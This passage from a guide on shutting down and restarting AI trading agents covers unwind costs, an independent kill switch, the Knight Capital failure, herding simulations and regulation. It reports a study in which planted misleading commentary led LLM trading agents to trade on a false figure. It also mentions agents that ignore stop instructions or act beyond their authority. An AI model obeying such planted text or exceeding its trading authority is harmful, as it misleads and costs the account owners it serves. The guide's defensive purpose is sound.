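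The first three steps should take minutes, and nobody should delay them to find out what went wrong. The operator has to check the holdings with the broker after the cancellations, because an order can go through while its cancellation is on its way. If the agent's records show 10,000 shares but an order for another 2,000 has gone through, selling 10,000 leaves 2,000 shares that nobody is watching.

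### Holding, hedging or selling

Suppose an agent has put $400,000 of a $1 million account into one small company. The shares have a beta of 1.5 and a daily volatility of 4 per cent, and investors trade about $2 million worth a day. The market is falling when the operator stops the agent.

Selling has a cost that the last quoted price doesn't show, because a large order pushes the price down. The square-root law, a widely used approximation, estimates the effect:

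price impact = daily volatility × √(order size / daily trading volume)

For this position, the impact is 4 per cent times the square root of 0.2, or about 1.8 per cent. The first shares sell before the price has moved far, so the average cost is lower than the full impact. In a simulation of AI-managed portfolios, *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) charges the seller half the impact, which is $3,600 here. If the gap between buying and selling prices is 0.5 per cent, the seller also loses half of that gap, or $1,000, for a total of $4,600.

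To hedge, the operator would keep the shares and sell $600,000 of index futures (1.5 times $400,000), a position that gains when the market falls. The table compares the three choices over the next month, ignoring the small cost of trading the futures.

| Next month | Hold | Hedge | Sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market falls 10%, shares follow their beta | -$60,000 | $0 | -$4,600 |
| Market falls 10%, shares lose a further 20% on company news | -$140,000 | -$80,000 | -$4,600 |
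| Market rises 10%, shares follow their beta | +$60,000 | $0 | -$4,600 |
| Market rises 10%, shares lose 20% on company news | -$20,000 | -$80,000 | -$4,600 |

Hedging removes only market risk, and most of the danger in a concentrated position comes from the company. In the last case, the hedged account does worse than one that held the shares without a hedge. The futures also lose $60,000 if the market rises 10 per cent, and the account must pay this in cash as the losses occur, while any gain on the shares is unrealised. A hedge suits the ten-strategy example account much better, because the market accounts for about 95 per cent of its variance.

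Selling usually makes sense when a position in one company is far above its limit. The cost of selling rises in a crisis but stays small relative to the risk of keeping the position. If volatility doubled and trading volume halved, the price impact would cost about $10,000. For a large company with a daily volatility of 2 per cent and $5 billion of daily trading, it would cost about $36. Price impact is therefore rarely a good reason for a private investor to keep a large company's shares.

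Selling gradually helps only a little. In Kohli's version of the formula, where 5 per cent of the price pressure fades each day, spreading the sale over five days lowers the peak impact only from 1.8 to 1.7 per cent. Meanwhile, the unsold shares could easily gain or lose $17,500.

Holding a position is reasonable if it is within its limits and the shutdown had another cause, such as a fault in how the agent sends orders. It may also be the only choice when the exchange has halted trading. Holding may not be possible in a leveraged account, because the broker can sell the position without asking.

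### A stop that works without the agent

A shutdown must not depend on the software it is meant to stop. An instruction to stop trading is only another input to a language model, and a model that is slow or stuck may not act on it. An outage at the model's provider can leave the agent unable to respond while its orders are still open. If a data feed freezes, the last price stays on the screen, so the market looks calm.

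The stop should therefore run as a separate program on another computer, with its own login at the broker. Like the risk gate, it should rely on the broker's data and block purchases when prices are out of date. If the agent hasn't returned a valid decision for 15 minutes, the program can also block purchases until a person has looked into it. If the program fails too, the fallback is to phone the broker, and at least two people should be authorised to do so.

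Operators should rehearse stopping and restarting the strategy on a small account. They can cut the connection to the model in one drill, freeze the price feed in another, and switch off the agent's computer in a third. In each drill, they should measure the time from the decision to stop until the broker confirms that no orders remain.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost control of the system that sent its orders to the market. A software fault caused this, not a change in the market, and no AI agent was choosing investments. But the case shows in unusual detail how a firm can fail to stop an automated system. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the SEC, the American securities regulator.

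Knight had stopped using an order-handling function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't test the function again. In July 2012 a technician installing new software missed one of eight servers. The new software used the same setting that had once turned on Power Peg, so when the market opened on 1 August, Power Peg started running on the eighth server and sent orders without a working counter to stop it.

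Knight's system bought and sold 397 million shares in about 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted long positions in 80 stocks and $3.15 billion of short positions in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by over 10 per cent.

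Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error called "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. At the open, senior employees saw a large position growing in an account with a $2 million limit that no software enforced. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, didn't display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

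Knight also had no procedure for such an incident. Its technology staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading, and they made things worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working. This activated Power Peg there too. An operator who switches a live agent back to last week's prompt or model takes a similar risk, because the older version may not work with the current set-up.

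The SEC (2013) concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight had automatic shutdowns triggered by losses for some strategies in one trading group, but not for the order system. It paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under its market access rule.

Knight had shown some of the same weaknesses in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices based on it. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders or whether they could detect old data.

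### When many agents sell at once

A stop that is sensible for one account can do damage if thousands of accounts use it. If five accounts each sell the $400,000 position from the earlier example on the same day, together they sell as many shares as normally trade in a day. Under the square-root law, the price falls 4 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent if one sold alone, and the impact costs each seller $8,000 instead of $3,600. In the best-known case, in August 2007, quantitative funds with similar portfolios probably added to each other's losses by selling.

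Kohli simulates this problem in a market of 20 large American shares. The agents use fixed rules, not language models, but their forecasts resemble each other about as much as studies have found real models' outputs do. Half of them cut exposure when volatility rises, and 30 per cent halve it when the client's drawdown passes 15 per cent. The main measure is how far the agents' own trades push the market down over five days in the worst 1 per cent of cases.

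That figure was at least 0.62 per cent when agents managed 1 per cent of the market, 1.41 per cent when they managed 5 and 2.16 per cent when they managed 15. It was roughly 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with advisers that had the same forecasts but reviewed each client only once a month. Kohli tested several remedies with agents managing 5 per cent of the market:

| Remedy | Change in the worst-case fall caused by agents |
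|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers instead of one dominant provider | No measurable effect |
| Trades spread over five days | -24% |
| Trades spread over ten days | -36% |
| Different risk-rule settings for each agent | -52% |
| Cap on the agents' combined trading when it is heavy | -27% to -59% |
| Five-day trading, different settings and a medium cap together | -63% |

The market as a whole fell when risk rules made many agents cut their holdings at the same time. Using more model providers didn't help, because the agents' forecasts mostly moved money from one share to another. Giving agents different settings worked best against rules based on volatility, reducing the effect by 65 per cent, while slower trading worked better against drawdown rules, reducing it by 34 per cent. Using more providers did help when one provider's model was wrong. False information lowered the market by 1.05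 per cent when it reached only the dominant provider, which served 80 per cent of the agents, and by 0.19 per cent when it reached only one of ten equal providers.

Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing a tenth of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points, and the combined remedies cut that to 2.5, with a margin of error of 2.6. In 2008 and 2022, the agents did not make the low point deeper, because they sold early and bought back before the decline ended. The danger in the simulation therefore comes mainly from fast crashes.

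The percentage reductions are more trustworthy than the size of the falls. The worst-case fall was 1.41 per cent in one set of runs and 1.95 per cent in another, though both appear to use the same baseline. The combined remedies reduced the effect by 59 to 70 per cent under 14 alternative assumptions. But the simulation has no investors who deliberately buy when agents are selling, and there are no data yet on how much real agents trade together. A single independent researcher did the work.

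Language-model agents can also stabilise a market. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a single share whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later dropped to $90. Agents built on Claude or Gemini models saw the price and an estimate of the true value, and traded alongside participants who bought and sold at random. As agents replaced more of the random traders, the price stayed closer to the true value. With only agents trading, the average gap was between $1.33 and $2.10, depending on the model.

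The effect reversed when all the agents received the same misleading commentary. In every round they read eight comments saying the estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high and telling them to trade on a lower figure. With only agents in the market, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time, against 100 per cent with neutral comments.

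Both results depend on the information Ross and colleagues gave the agents. The agents received a reliable estimate of a share's true value, which no real trading agent has. The misleading comments included an instruction to use the wrong figure, so the test partly measures whether agents follow instructions. Ross and colleagues also found that more capable models behaved more alike, after accounting for their response to the gap between price and value, whether or not the same company made them. That finding is based on only seven models.

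The two simulations' results are compatible because their agents trade for different reasons. The agents in the Ross study trade on their estimate of a share's value, so they buy when the price falls below it. Many of Kohli's agents sell because a risk rule requires it, regardless of how they value the share. A drawdown limit could therefore make an agent that would have steadied the market add to the fall instead. Neither study tested language models with such limits.

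The results are another reason for the operator of a large fleet to stagger the accounts' triggers. The owner of a single account can choose a different trigger from the one in a popular template, since many of the template's users may sell at the same point.

### What the law requires of firms

In the United States, the main rule on stopping faulty orders is Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still listed it in July 2026. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls designed to block orders that look mistaken or duplicated, or that exceed preset credit or capital limits for each customer and for the firm as a whole. A broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

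*Market Access*, from FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, says the controls must work before a trade takes place and, with limited exceptions, the broker itself must control them. A broker therefore generally can't rely on a customer's own risk gate. FINRA's inspections still find weaknesses, and its *Market Access Rule* lists several: limits set at unreasonable levels, poor procedures for reversing temporary increases in limits, and firms that rely on several separate control systems without considering their combined effect.

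Article 12 of the EU's standard on algorithmic trading, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, requires investment firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, on every trading venue they use. The European Commission calls this "kill functionality". Firms must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. Article 12 covers only the second step of the shutdown procedure, because it does not require firms to sell or hedge what they already hold.

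The regulation also requires firms to assess their own trading systems, algorithms and strategies every year. The risk management function writes the report, internal audit checks it if the firm has an audit department, and senior management approves it. The firm must correct any deficiencies. The annual stress test must include the kill function. Under Article 11 of the European Commission text, a person chosen by senior management must review any material change before it goes live.

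The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys explains that the UK kept this regulation when it left the EU and that the handbook of the British regulator, the FCA, supplements it. The UK and EU versions can now change separately, so a firm that operates in both places needs to check both. The FCA's 2025 review of ten trading firms found that most understood their obligations but that compliance varied widely, according to a summary by the law firm CMS. GRIP's *FCA shares findings following UK review of algorithmic trading controls* notes that the review created no new duties.

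### Guidance on AI agents

Regulators have so far mostly applied existing rules to AI agents. FINRA's annual oversight report discussed the risks of agents for the first time in December 2025. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that firms are responsible for complying with FINRA's rules whatever technology they use. In January 2026 FINRA published observations on agents, including ones that design strategies and execute trades. Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) reports that one danger FINRA named was an agent acting beyond its intended authority. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* noted that there were no formal rule changes yet.

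In Britain, the FCA has told firms that they and their senior managers are responsible for an AI system even if another company supplied it. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* adds that firms should be able to show how much autonomy a system has and how they control its risks during market stress. Calling a business a technology provider doesn't exempt it from authorisation. The FCA also expects firms to prepare for customers who use agents, for example by working out what an agent is allowed to do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong.

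Democratic members of the US House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC to explain its position on AI agents at retail brokers, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reported in July that their questions followed new AI trading tools from the broker Robinhood. The head of the broker Moomoo's American business estimated that agents could carry out about 20 per cent of its trading volume by the end of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*.

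### What protects a private person

The duties above fall on firms, not on a private person who runs an agent on their own account, although laws against market manipulation still apply to everyone. According to Realtid's *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI*, no authority in Sweden supervises private individuals' own agents, whereas an authorised firm that runs an algorithm for a customer must assess whether the service suits the customer and handle complaints. The Swedish regulator and ESMA warned in March 2025 that public AI tools have no duty to act in the user's best interest.

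In the United States, a broker's limits give an individual investor some protection. They may stop an agent from ordering $2 million of shares with $1 million in the account. But they exist to protect the broker and the market, so they won't necessarily stop an agent from putting all the money into one company or staying invested through a bear market.

Private investors therefore have to set up most of the protection themselves. The simplest measure is a separate account that holds only money the owner can afford to lose, with borrowing, short selling and derivatives switched off so that losses can't exceed the balance. The agent's login should not allow withdrawals. Before starting the agent, the owner should also find out how to cancel every order without it, since the broker may not be required to provide a single button for this.

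### Conditions for a restart

A strategy should trade again only after its operator has documented the cause of the problem, a repeat of the scenario tests, a smaller size and a new review date.

The explanation of the cause should cover both what started the problem and why the controls didn't contain it. Knight's response to its 2011 loss dealt mainly with what started it. If the agent bought too much because its memory came from a bull market, the operator should correct the memory and also find out why the exposure limit allowed the purchases. The reviewer can attribute a loss to bad luck if it is within the range stated beforehand and the review finds no fault. If the cause is a change in the market, the operator should write down what evidence would justify a restart, because a few days of rising prices are weak evidence that the old conditions have returned.

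The scenario tests should include a new one based on the episode that caused the shutdown. The agent should then run on live data for a while with the gate blocking every order, so that the operator can see what it would do. This also shows whether the agent would immediately buy back the positions a person has just sold, which could happen if its memory still describes them as good investments.

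Restarting a repaired agent at a small size is a cheap precaution if any remaining fault would show quickly. The example account is expected to earn $80,000 a year more than government bills, so a month at a quarter of its normal size costs about $5,000 in missed profit. If the repair has failed and the fault would cost $100,000 at full size, the smaller size saves $75,000. On average, the precaution saves money if the chance of a failed repair is above about 7 per cent. But a month of rising prices is a poor test for a fault that appears only when prices fall, so the operator should make the return to full size depend partly on how the agent handles a decline.

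The size also has to fit what remains of the owner's loss budget. If the owner's limit is a 30 per cent loss and the account has fallen from $1 million to $800,000, $100,000 of the budget is left. With a stress move of 26 per cent, the largest exposure is $100,000 divided by 0.26, or about $385,000, which is 48 per cent of the account. If the operator instead measured a new 30 per cent limit from $800,000, the account could fall to $560,000, a loss of 44 per cent from its original high. The operator can measure review triggers from a new starting point, but not the owner's final limit.

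Someone who did not make the repair should approve the restart and set the date of the next review. If the restart conditions are still unmet at an agreed deadline, the operator should retire the strategy permanently by deleting its code from live systems, cancelling its login at the broker and testing that it can no longer send an order. Unused code left on live systems can start trading again, as Knight's Power Peg did after nine years out of use.
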